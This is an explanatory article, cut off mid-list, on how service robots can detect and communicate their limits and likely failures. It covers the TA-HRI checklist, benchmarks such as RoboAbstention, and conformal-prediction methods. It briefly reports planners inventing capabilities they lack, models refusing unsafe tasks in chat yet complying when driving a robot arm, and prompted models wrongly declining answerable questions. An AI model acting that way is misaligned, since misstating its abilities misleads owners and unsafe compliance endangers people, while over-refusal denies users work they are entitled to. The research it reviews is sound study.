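# How service robots should tell users about their limits, the consequences and likely errors

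## What it means for a robot to state its limits

A service robot is a partly or fully autonomous robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production. Such robots vacuum floors at home, and in public places they answer questions, clean and make deliveries. Many of the people around them are owners, patients or passers-by with no training as operators, who often cannot tell what a robot can do by looking at it.

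In 2022 a group at Ulm University in Germany published a design recommendation for this problem. Kraus, Babel and colleagues (2022), in *The trustworthy and acceptable HRI checklist (TA-HRI)*, proposed that a robot should announce the situations in which it reaches its limits, explain what follows from them and warn of possible errors. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

Suppose the owner of a one-armed home robot tells it to put a glass vase on a shelf. If the shelf is higher than the arm can reach, the robot can't do it. If the shelf is within reach but the gripper often slips on smooth glass, the robot may succeed, or it may drop the vase and break it. The owner needs different information in the two cases. If the shelf is too high, the owner only needs to know that somebody else must do the job or that a lower shelf would work. If the gripper might slip, the owner has to decide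 whether to take the risk, and so needs to know roughly how likely a slip is and what damage it would cause.

### Limits, errors, faults and failures

A system limit is a boundary of what the robot can sense, decide or physically do, beyond which it cannot perform the task as intended, such as when a shelf is too high for it to reach. A likely error is a failure probable enough to matter on a task the robot can attempt, such as when its grip may slip.

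Engineers use "error" more narrowly. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) define a failure as a degraded state of ability that makes the robot's behaviour or service depart from what is ideal, normal or correct. An error is an electrical, logical or mechanical state of the system that can lead to a failure, and a fault is anything that causes an error. For example, a worn rubber pad on the gripper (fault) might lead the controller to register a firm hold while a glass vase is sliding (error), and the vase falls (failure). *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (2024) describes such a chain in a robot that keeps track of objects. Because a camera image was overexposed (fault), the robot did not detect a white glue bottle (error), and the bottle was missing from its account of the objects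 present (failure).

Under this scheme, the vase's owner worries about failures, and what Kraus and colleagues call "possible errors" are mostly failures too. The German version of their text uses *Fehler*, an everyday word that covers mistakes, faults and errors. There is a case for this loose usage. *Helping or watching it happen*, a 2026 study of how people respond when a robot fails in a turn-taking game, treats "error" and "failure" as interchangeable because the source of a breakdown is often unclear and users have to infer it from what they see the robot do. Someone looking at broken glass can't tell whether the camera, the controller or the rubber pad caused the damage. Below, "likely error" therefore keeps its everyday sense, while "fault" and "failure" keep the engineers' sense.

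The definition of failure that Honig and Oron-Gilad adopt also includes perceived failures, since people sometimes mistake intended but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction. For example, a robot that correctly works out that a shelf is too high, but stands still without stating this limit, looks broken to its owner.

Some cases fall between a limit and a likely error. Suppose the grasp works 40% of the time. Which definition fits better depends on the object. If the robot is picking up socks, a slip does no harm, and at least one of three independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The robot can attempt this task, so the 60% chance of failure on each try looks like a likely error. With a glass vase, the first slip ends the task, so an owner who wants the vase on the shelf in one piece could fairly say that the robot cannot do the job. The words "as intended" in the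 definition of a limit therefore imply a required level of reliability, which somebody has to set.

A 40% success rate may also be an average over different conditions. If four vases in ten are dry, a robot that holds every dry vase and drops every wet one will succeed 40% of the time. Telling the owner that the robot cannot hold wet glass would be far more useful than quoting the percentage, because the owner can dry the vase.

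Dim light can be described as either a fault or a limit. Honig and Oron-Gilad give poor illumination as an example of a fault, one that leads to an error in face recognition. Suppose that the home robot's camera finds the vase in daylight but never in a dark hallway. After a failed attempt, an engineer tracing the cause would call the darkness a fault. Before the attempt, the darkness marks a system limit that holds only in some conditions. Both descriptions are right, but the robot needs the second to warn its owner in time. Kraus and colleagues allow for this description, since they want the robot to communicate the *situations* in which limits exist, which a fixed list of abilities would not do. At dusk, when the camera finds the vase on some tries and misses it on others, the limit starts to become a likely error. There is no sharp line between the two, and the distinction matters little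 as long as the owner learns that the light is the problem.

### Limits and refusals

A robot refuses when it could carry out an instruction but doesn't because doing so would break a rule, create a danger or go against somebody's interest. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot taxi that will not make an illegal U-turn, even with nobody watching; a robot guide dog that will not obey its blind owner's command to go when going is unsafe; and an assistant robot that will not fetch a beer for an alcoholic. It also includes a robot that brings no sandwich because it cannot get the ingredients. This case is closer to a limit, although the problem is the missing ingredients rather than the robot's abilities.

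The paper also calls for a chain of command that lets the user override the machine's objection. This suggests a practical way to tell a refusal from a limit, which is to ask whether an override would change what the robot can do. A user can override a refusal to make a U-turn, but not the length of the robot's arm. If a robot words a limit as a refusal, the owner may waste time insisting. If it words a refusal as a limit, for example by saying it can't reach a shelf it has only been forbidden to use, the owner will get a false idea of what the arm can do and be misled the next time.

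A limit and a refusal sometimes coincide. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor asking a robot to carry a crate stacked above the robot's rated capacity, and sets out three possible responses: the robot lifts the crate despite the risk of dropping it, declines while expressing worry about harm, or declines and offers to bring a dolly. A rated capacity is usually below the most that the motors can lift, so the robot might well get the crate off the ground, and in that sense declining is a refusal. But carrying the crate as intended includes not dropping it, which the rating doesn't guarantee for heavier loads, so declining also reflects a limit. In the third response, the robot says that it "cannot lift this safely", which is accurate in both senses and doesn't imply that the lift is physically impossible. The supervisor can still get the crate moved with the dolly.

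### The 2022 checklist

The recommendation is one of 60 design topics that Kraus and colleagues compiled, each with a question for designers and one or more suggested answers. Its question, under the heading "Transparent communication", is whether system boundaries are "transparent and comprehensible". The authors mark it as relevant to both private homes and public places.

To build the list, they first searched the literature for existing ethical, safety, privacy and interaction guidelines, added factors known to affect trust and acceptance, and drafted a first version. They then sent a questionnaire with eleven open questions to 12 experts and received five completed copies, each filled in jointly by a group. The questions were broad, such as what general requirements a cooperative robot must fulfil, so the experts were not voting on individual items. Further rounds of discussion followed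 with psychologists, computer scientists, engineers and robot manufacturers in RobotKoop, a German research project that ran from 2018 to 2021, and with specialists in ethics and data protection.

This is a sensible way to collect good ideas, but it doesn't test them. The paper states that its recommendations are not indisputable rules and that some will not suit every robot, task or user. The list isn't based on a single theoretical model, and the paper describes systematic validation as future work. The paper also doesn't measure what happens when one robot follows this recommendation and another does not.

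Other items on the checklist complicate this. One is whether the robot communicates its current reliability and "probability of error", but the matching recommendation is only to communicate errors and limitations promptly. Two more items favor saying less. By default, the robot should say only what the task requires, and it should keep queries and task-related information to the minimum that suits the user. A designer trying to follow all these items has to decide which limits are worth mentioning, and the checklist offers no method for deciding.

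### What the cited source supports

For this item Kraus and colleagues cite only Nevejans (2016), *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, without a page number. The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee commissioned the study from Nevejans, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, but it carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own.

In the passage closest to this topic, on human liberty, Nevejans argues that a robot should respect people's decisions, so that a person can always make it obey. But she adds that if an order could endanger the user or others, the robot should "issue a risk alert that the person can understand" before obeying, adapted to the person's age, awareness and understanding. If third parties could be in danger, the robot should have an absolute veto.

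The passage supports the part of the recommendation that the robot itself should warn people, in terms they can follow, about harm an instruction may cause. It does not mention system limits or likely errors. A dangerous order triggers the alert, even if the robot is fully capable of carrying it out. The passage therefore applies if the owner wants the vase on a shelf above a child's bed, but not if the robot's arm is just too short to reach. Elsewhere in the study, Nevejans notes that a producer may be liable for telling customers too little about a robot's dangers, but that duty falls on the company, not on a robot during a task.

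The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics came closer. Kraus and colleagues list it among the guidelines they consulted but do not cite it for this item. An annex contains a model "licence for users" with a reminder that "any robot may have perceptual, cognitive and actuation limitations", meaning limits in sensing, deciding and physically acting. A companion licence for designers calls on them to consider uncertainty in interpretation and action, as well as possible robotic or human failures. The resolution therefore leaves users to be aware of limits and designers to analyse failures, but neither licence requires the robot to announce anything. The full recommendation, with its announcement, explanation and warning, is best read as the Ulm group's own proposal, which the 2016 study partly supports.

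### Three meanings of transparency

Researchers do not agree on what makes a robot transparent. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) compares several definitions. Miller (2014) called transparency "essentially the opposite of unpredictability". Kim and Hinds (2006) described it as "the robot offering explanations of its actions". Wortham and colleagues (2017) defined it as the extent to which users understand the robot's ability, intent and situational constraints.

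These definitions give different results for a robot that might drop a vase. A robot whose gripper drops every vase is highly predictable, so after a few breakages it would count as transparent on Miller's definition, even if it had never warned its owner. On Kim and Hinds's definition, the robot would only have to explain the accident afterwards, whether or not the owner could follow the explanation. Wortham and colleagues' definition fits the recommendation best. It is the only one that mentions ability and constraints, which include a robot's limits. It also makes transparency depend on what the user understands, so an announcement that nobody understands does not make a robot more transparent. Here, transparency means the degree to which people can understand what a robot is doing, what it can do and what it will do next.

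The choice also affects measurement. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a questionnaire on perceived transparency with 1,223 participants, who judged robots in pictures or videos. They started with 64 statements and kept 26, which fell into three groups: illegibility (how hard the robot is to make sense of), explainability and predictability. None of the 26 covers whether the person knows what the robot cannot do or how often it fails. A robot could score near the top of this scale without ever disclosing a limit, so a high score would be weak evidence that its designers had followed the recommendation.

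### Calibrated trust and overtrust

The usual reason to tell people about a robot's limits is to match their trust to what the robot can do. Most research in this area follows Lee and See, who in 2004 defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's capabilities and reliability. An owner who lets the robot carry plastic cups but places the glass vase by hand may trust it about the right amount. Kraus and colleagues stress that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. Too little trust is also a problem, because people then don't use a robot that could help them.

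Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the robot can do. It leads people to give a robot tasks it was not designed for, or to stand too close to it. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues distinguish overtrust, in which a person actively assumes that the system is more capable than it is, from complacency, which is a lapse in vigilance. They also report a more exact definition by Wagner and colleagues, in which a person misunderstands the risk of an action by underestimating the possible loss, the chance that the robot will make a mistake, or both.

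That definition helps to explain why the recommendation has three parts. Suppose the vase is worth €300 and the owner puts the chance of a slip at 5%, when it is 60%. The owner expects an average loss of €15, but the actual average is €180. A warning about likely errors corrects the owner's estimate of the chance, and a statement of consequences corrects their estimate of the loss, which may be larger than the price of the vase if a toddler plays on that floor. Stating a limit addresses another mistake, which Aroyo and colleagues take from Borenstein and colleagues: accepting a risk because the robot appears able to do something it cannot do at all.

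Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that transparency may also lead people to trust a robot too much or overload them with information. In their second experiment, people who watched the more transparent robot trusted its performance more, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The experiment did not test whether this higher trust was more accurate.

Trust also differs from reliance, which is what people actually do: leave the task to the robot, watch it or take over. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's erratic behaviour made it seem less reliable and less trustworthy, yet participants were just as willing to follow its instructions, including unusual ones that damaged property or leaked information. In an emergency staged by Robinette and colleagues, people tended to follow a robot that had already behaved faultily instead of the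 emergency signs. Participants in both studies had seen the robot go wrong, so ignorance of its errors cannot fully explain what they did.

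## Recognising a request the robot cannot carry out

Before a robot can tell users about a limit, its software has to detect that a request exceeds it. The simplest method is to compare the request with limits the designer has written down.

### Declared limits

Suppose the designer of the one-armed home robot has recorded three limits: the gripper reaches 1.3 metres above the floor, the arm lifts 2 kg, and the camera needs at least 50 lux, about the light in a dim living room. When the owner asks for the vase on the shelf, the robot measures the shelf's height with its depth camera, looks up a typical weight for a vase and reads its light sensor. If the shelf is at 1.6 metres, the robot finds before it moves that the shelf is 30 centimetres too high, and it can tell the owner that a shelf at 1.3 metres would work.

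The check is reliable only if its input values are accurate, and a camera can't measure weight. A cardboard box may hold pillows or books, and a ceramic vase may be full of water. The robot can raise the object a centimetre, read the load on its motors and put it down again if the load is too high, but then it discovers the limit only after starting the task. The light reading can also mislead, because a sensor on the robot's body measures the light in the room, not at the back of the cupboard where the vase stands.

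A robot that checks reach and payload separately can accept a request it can't carry out, because the weight an arm can hold depends on how far it reaches. An object puts a turning force on the shoulder joint equal to its weight times its horizontal distance from the joint. If that joint is the weakest part, and ignoring the arm's own weight, an arm that can hold at most 2 kg at 40 centimetres can hold only 1 kg at 80 centimetres. A request to put a 1.5 kg vase on a shelf 80 centimetres away would pass both checks, but the arm couldn't hold the vase there. The designer can fix this by declaring a payload for each distance.

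Limits that nobody declared are harder to deal with. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a paper on how autonomous systems can assess their own competence, discusses a more general form of the check, in which the system tracks whether its designers' assumptions still hold. The paper's objection is that designers cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter, or list every way the world may violate them. A designer who declares limits on reach, payload and lighting may never think of a glass shelf that the depth camera cannot detect. Declared limits are still worth checking first, because the check takes little computation and a failed check shows which limit rules out the request, but a pass means only that no foreseen limit applies.

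### Eight reasons to hold back

Owners give instructions in sentences, which a robot must relate to limits declared as numbers. Many recent robots do this with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes a camera image and an instruction and writes a plan. Such a model can write a plausible plan for almost any instruction, including one that the robot cannot carry out. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboAbstention, a benchmark that measures how often these models abstain when they should, across eight categories of instruction. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall score, and for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model made for planning robot actions.

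| Category | Example | Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | Say whether an orange smells bad, with no sensor for smell | 1,067 | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Physical infeasibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Contradictory instructions | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 36.3% | 16.6% |
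| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 28.5% | 7.0% |
| Missing referent | Fetch a rubber duck when there is none in view | 1,250 | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Ambiguous referent | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Underspecified intent | Move "that" over "there", with no gesture or earlier conversation | 1,246 | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Subjective intent | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 242 | 31.8% | 60.3% |
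| All | | 6,069 | 39.0% | 16.5% |

Only missing capability and physical infeasibility are system limits in the sense used here. In the other six categories, the instruction is unclear or mistaken, and the owner can usually fix it by answering a question or rewording the request. Yeke and colleagues group contradictory instructions with the two kinds of limit because all three block execution. But a contradiction is a problem with the wording, which a better arm or an extra sensor wouldn't solve. No robot could carry out the request about the keyboard and the cup either, but there the owner has said clearly what they want and physics prevents it, so the robot can treat the case like a shelf that is too high.

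Of the 6,069 instructions, 1,117 (about 18%) involve limits, and these cover a narrow range. The missing capabilities are mostly senses, such as smell, hearing and feeling temperature. All 50 physically infeasible instructions involve an object too large for a container, so none of them tests reach, payload or lighting.

This follows from how the team built the benchmark. They took 1,250 images, 250 from each of five robotics datasets, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe each one as a structured list of objects with their sizes, states and locations. Fixed rules then checked each list for problems, for instance by comparing an object's size class with a container's, and templates turned the results into sentences. The descriptions also flag objects that probably weigh more than 10 kg, the assumed payload, but the rules use this flag to exclude heavy objects from the infeasible pairs. The size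 rule is itself a declared-limit check. It takes a few lines of code, yet the best planner tested caught only about a quarter of the cases it produced. A robot could run the same rule on its planner's output before moving, although any mistake in the scene description would carry over into the check.

### How often the planners held back

Yeke's team tested six main models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 39.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26.4%), Llama 4 Maverick (18.8%), Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview (16.5%), GPT-5.4 (12.9%) and Qwen 3.5 27B (9.2%). On the two kinds of limit alone, the rates work out at 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19% for the robotics model and 8% for GPT-5.4. A separate model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each answer as acting or abstaining. Its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200, so scoring errors can't explain results this low.

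When GPT-5.4 should have abstained, it most often picked one of several possible objects and went ahead. When the robot lacked a sense it needed, the model tended to invent a workaround, such as squeezing an object to find out whether it was soft, though the robot had no sense of touch, or carrying an item to an "odor sensor area" that did not exist. An owner who heard such a plan would get a false idea of what the robot can sense.

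More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of all instructions with reasoning off and 9.8% with it set to high. For instructions that required a capability the robot lacked, the rate rose from 25.6% with reasoning off to 40.9% at the low setting, then fell to 24.7% at the high one. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to construct workarounds.

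Some of the low scores are easier to excuse. The standard prompt described the robot's abilities and told the model to respond with what it would do to complete the task, without mentioning that it could decline. Each model also saw only one still image. If an owner wants the rubber duck and it isn't in view, a useful robot might look in the next room, but the benchmark counts a plan to search for it and fetch it as a failure to abstain. Following an order to switch off a monitor that is already off is also usually harmless. These objections apply much less to requests that exceed the robot's abilities, such as those that require a sense of smell, because the robot can't gain a missing ability by searching.

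The closest evidence on newer models is about whether they refuse unsafe tasks, rather than whether they recognise tasks they cannot do. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares models' responses to unsafe tasks in text and when controlling a robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text, respectively, but none in 201 trials on a physical robot. RoboAbstention scores written answers, so if models show the same gap with tasks they cannot do, a good score might not carry over to a model that is moving the arm. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found a related weakness in software agents. When the researchers made tasks infeasible by removing a necessary tool, the best model still carried on with 23.5% of them.

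### Refusing tasks the robot could do

Better prompts greatly increased abstention in RoboAbstention. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 18.2% with the standard prompt, 90.8% when the prompt included an explicit policy on when to abstain, and 93.6% when it also included worked examples. With both additions, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4% to 88.6%.

The policy and the examples cover the same eight categories as the test, which makes the test easier. A more serious problem is that every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The longest prompt does include one feasible task, picking up a blue sponge, and instructs the model to act when a task is clear and possible. But the team did not test whether the prompted models still carried out feasible tasks, so the 93.6% could come from a planner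 that recognises its limits or from one that also refuses tasks it could do.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested whether robots that answer questions about a home decline the right ones. Their benchmark has 1,636 questions that the robot can answer from what it has seen and 1,636 that it should decline, some because it would have to open a box or operate a device. With a prompt that encouraged abstention, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model, declined 75.9% of the questions it should decline, up from 28.6%. But precision, the share of its abstentions that were correct, fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. These figures imply that it wrongly declined about 58% of the answerable questions, up from about 9%. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60%, so the model declined more often but was no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. With a more detailed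 prompt, a second system, which explored the home itself, declined almost every question, answerable or not.

A larger planner might perform better than a 7-billion-parameter model, and answering questions differs from planning movements. Even so, this is a strong reason not to treat 93.6% as the rate at which a prompted robot recognises its limits.

After fine-tuning on examples, the same Qwen model scored better, catching 83% of the cases with 89% precision. But the scores barely changed when Wu and colleagues replaced the images with random ones, and a simple classifier given only the words did about as well. The model had learned which phrasings usually call for abstention, but whether a robot can "put the vase on the shelf" depends on the shelf. Since RoboAbstention builds its instructions from 171 templates, a planner trained on them could also learn to rely on phrasing.

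Some designers give the robot an explicit way to decline. The policy in *RationalVLA* (2025), for example, has a special output for rejecting defective instructions. The robot must still judge when to use it. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot searches a building for objects that may not be there, shows that adding a "not found" action can make the robot give up before it has looked properly. A planner may also refuse a feasible instruction because it failed to clarify it. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) describes a planner that ran out of clarification rounds without learning which of two objects the user meant, and then declared the instruction impossible.

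A fair test would pair each impossible request with a possible one that is otherwise the same. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) does this for instructions with a false premise, starting both versions from the same scene. The pairing also helps to distinguish refusing from failing. If a robot doesn't put a vase on a shelf that is too high for it, it may have recognised the limit or tried and missed, and its attempt at a shelf within reach helps to show which.

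### Letting the robot work out that it is unsure

Prompting relies on the model's own output to determine whether it should abstain. Another approach is to record the model's confidence on past requests with known answers, and use that record to set how confident it must be before the robot acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

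For each request, KnowNo goes through four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that action. (Scoring whole sentences would work badly, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.)
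3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a fixed threshold.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration. Suppose a designer wants the right action to be in the set at least 80% of the time, and has nine past requests for which somebody has marked the right action. The model's confidence in the right action was:

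0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10.

Subtracting each from 1 gives a score for how badly the model did:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90.

With N calibration requests and an allowed error rate ε, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65, so the threshold is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

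Now the owner says "put the vase on the shelf", and there are two vases on the table. The model gives 0.48 to moving the glass vase, 0.38 to moving the clay one and less than 0.10 to each of the other options. Moving the glass vase and moving the clay one both score above the threshold, so the robot asks which vase the owner means. If there were only one vase and the model gave 0.85 to moving it, only that action would be above the threshold, and the robot would do it without asking.

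The 80% comes from ranking the new request's score with the nine old ones. If the new request comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being among the eight lowest, and whenever it is, the right action clears the threshold.

This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If a model is often confidently wrong, the right actions get low confidence during calibration, so the threshold drops, the sets grow, and the robot asks the owner more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual language model with GPT-3.5 on a set of kitchen tasks, the plans succeeded about as often, but the share of requests that needed help rose from 67% to 86%. A later section discusses whether this is worth the owner's time.

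### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the set will contain the right action at the chosen rate. To get a correct plan, a person must still answer the robot's question correctly. In a small test of ten ambiguous tasks, *OntoPlan* (2026), a planning system that asks for clarification, reached the goal eight times when users answered its questions and once when it got a fixed automatic reply.

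The chosen rate is also an average, both over the calibration requests the designer happens to collect and over the requests the robot later receives. With only nine calibration requests and a target of 80%, there is about a 7% chance that the true rate is below 60%. Ren and colleagues used 400 requests and adjusted the threshold so that the target holds with 99% probability for the set they collected. The rate can also differ between kinds of request. A robot that handles twice as many socks as glasses could meet an 80% target by including the right action 95% of the time for socks and 50% of the time for glassware.

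KnowNo in its original form detects unclear instructions much better than it detects a robot's limits. The biggest gap is that it covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can perform it. If the shelf is too high, the model may still give a score of 0.9 to putting the vase there, because that is what the owner wants, and the robot then acts without asking. Option E doesn't solve this, since it means that the right action is missing from the list, not that no action would work. In the kitchen trials, where the target was 85%, the plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

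The counting argument also requires new requests to come from the same source as the old ones, and a home can differ from the calibration data in many ways. The owner may use other words for things, own unfamiliar objects or keep the lights low. Suppose that in one home the model's confidence in the right action falls below the unchanged threshold of 0.35 for four requests in ten. The set then includes the right action only 60% of the time. The method would not alert the robot to this, and if the model were confident in wrong actions, the robot might even ask fewer questions than before. *SAFECAST* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that monitor a working robot for failures, because their designers generally set the thresholds under the original conditions, which then change.

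One remedy is to calibrate the robot in the home. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its calibration requests together with the person it will serve. For tasks with several steps, labelling 400 examples took them about four hours, which is a lot to expect of a new owner of a cleaning robot. The data would also go out of date when the household moved or bought new furniture.

The method can still work when conditions differ from those used for calibration. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) calibrated a planner on simulated rooms with keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions in a miniature town with cars, traffic cones and fire hydrants. The planner produced a correct plan, with help when it asked, in 98.1% of the missions, above the 95% target. But the town had a smaller map and the same four kinds of mission, and the planner received object positions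 as text instead of having to infer them from a camera image. A real home could differ much more from the simulated rooms.

### Later versions of the method

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted the robot to ask fewer questions. They fine-tuned the language model with a penalty for sets that contain both the right action and a strong alternative. At the 95% target, the robot needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of coverage.

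Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the robot still asks the right ones. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear version and an ambiguous one, and tests KnowNo and two related methods on 800 examples from the collection. The methods mostly asked about everything or about nothing, and prompting the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, so current models may do better. The result is still a useful warning, because the guarantee limits how often the right action is missing from the set but doesn't ensure that the robot asks at sensible moments.

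*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) challenges the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. The system generates ten possible movements from the robot's own control software and predicts what each would lead to. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, and a second one compares them with the instruction. The list of choices also includes "none of the above". Conformal prediction then produces a set of options, as before. If the set contains a single movement, the robot acts. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the user wants. If it contains only "none of the above", none of the movements the robot can generate would do the job, so it asks a person to take over and guide the arm.

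This method comes much closer to recognising a limit. If every predicted attempt ends with the vase below the shelf, the system can identify the robot, rather than the instruction, as the problem. In tests that included placing a cup in a bin and fitting a block into a hole, the set contained the right choices at least 85% of the time, which was the target. The method still depends on accurate predictions and descriptions, and the team calibrated it on 80 examples for a handful of tasks. If the set contains one movement and "none of the above", the system treats the instruction as ambiguous and asks the user what they meant, even though the real doubt may be whether the arm can carry it out.

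*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that control the robot's movements directly. It calibrates the threshold for calling in an expert on complete attempts at a task, so the threshold depends on whether the whole job succeeds, including the effect of an early slip on later steps. This accounts for cases where the plan is correct but the robot fails to finish the task, though collecting the data requires running full attempts. However, crossing the threshold shows only that the robot needs help, not why. The owner won't know whether to clear a lower shelf or turn on the light, so the robot would still need something like the declared-limit check to find out which.

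## Estimating the chance of failure

Once a request has passed the checks for limits, the owner needs to know how likely the attempt is to go wrong. A robot can estimate this from its record on similar tasks, from simulated runs before it starts, or from what its sensors and software detect while it works. The record is easy to check but is little help with a task the robot has never tried. A simulation can cover new tasks if the robot has a good enough model of the world. Monitoring uses what is actually happening, but it may detect a problem, such as a vase starting to slide, too late for the robot to ask the owner what to do.

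### What makes an estimate calibrated

An estimate is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the one-armed home robot has stated its chance of success before each of 100 jobs, and the owner has noted what happened:

| Stated chance of success | Jobs | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

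The robot's estimates were accurate for the hardest jobs and overconfident for the rest. The average gap between the stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of jobs, is (50 × 18 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 12 percentage points. Statisticians call this the expected calibration error.

Some of that gap may be luck. If the robot's true chance of success were 70%, 30 jobs would usually produce between 16 and 26 successes, so 18 would not be unusual. But if its true chance were 90%, only 36 successes in 50 jobs would be extremely unlikely. The designer can correct this overestimate by having the robot announce 72% whenever its software calculates 90%, which works as long as future jobs resemble the logged ones.

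A calibrated estimate can still be of little use. The robot from the first section, which holds dry vases and drops wet ones, would be perfectly calibrated if it gave its average of 40% for every vase. It would be just as well calibrated, and far more helpful, if it checked each vase for water and gave 100% or 0%.

### Using the robot's record

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes software that stores a probability of success for each action, such as picking up a particular kind of object, and updates it after every attempt. If the robot has never tried an action, the software multiplies the probabilities of the action's steps. In the paper's example, a small humanoid robot performs a dance made up of seven arm and head movements. If each movement works 95% of the time, the dance works 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of the time. A basic movement with no history gets a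 placeholder probability of 0.5, so one untried movement in the dance would cut the estimate to 37%.

Multiplying the steps' chances of success is only correct if the steps fail independently. Suppose that gripping, lifting, carrying and placing a vase each work 90% of the time. The product is 66%. But if the only failures come from the one vase in ten that is wet, and a wet vase would fail at any step, the true chance of success is 90%. The product can also be too high, for example if the robot counts a crooked grip as a success and then drops the vase while carrying it. Frasca and colleagues note that the right way to combine probabilities depends on the action. They demonstrated that a robot could answer questions about its chances, but didn't test whether the answers were accurate.

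Short records also give imprecise estimates. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 40% and 90%. The robot can narrow this range by including more attempts, but then somebody has to decide which attempts are similar enough to count.

*Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a way to automate part of that decision. A neural network turns the camera image into a list of numbers, and the software measures how much this list differs from those of places the robot has seen before. If even the most similar list differs a lot, the robot asks a person whether it is competent here. Otherwise, it reuses the answer for the most similar place. The team tested this on images recorded by a robot driving through an office building, where the task was to find people. A person confirmed that the robot detected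 people well in the corridors but not in a lab, where they were sitting down or hidden behind desks. On a second pass along the same route, the robot needed no more help.

A competence score of 0.9 means that the place looks very much like one where somebody called the robot competent, not that the robot succeeds there nine times in ten. Burghouts and colleagues point out that deep learning models are often overconfident in unfamiliar places, so they ask a person to judge whether the robot is competent. But a kitchen can look familiar and still differ in a way that matters, such as a film of grease on the glasses.

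### Simulating the task first

A robot with a model of its surroundings can simulate a task before attempting it. The best-developed method for turning these simulations into a statement for the user is the outcome assessment in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework from the University of Colorado Boulder. The framework defines "self-confidence" as the robot's estimate of its own ability to reach a goal. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) lists five factors: whether the robot has understood the request, whether its model matches the world, whether its planning method is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable (the factor that the outcome assessment covers), and what its past experience suggests.

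It works as follows:

1. The designer gives points for good results and subtracts points for bad ones. The user sets a threshold, which is the lowest total they would accept.
2. The robot simulates the task many times and calculates the total for each run.
3. For each run above the threshold, the software takes the margin by which it exceeds it. It adds up these margins and divides by the number of all runs. The result is the upper partial moment, or UPM. The shortfalls of the runs below the threshold give the lower partial moment, or LPM, in the same way.
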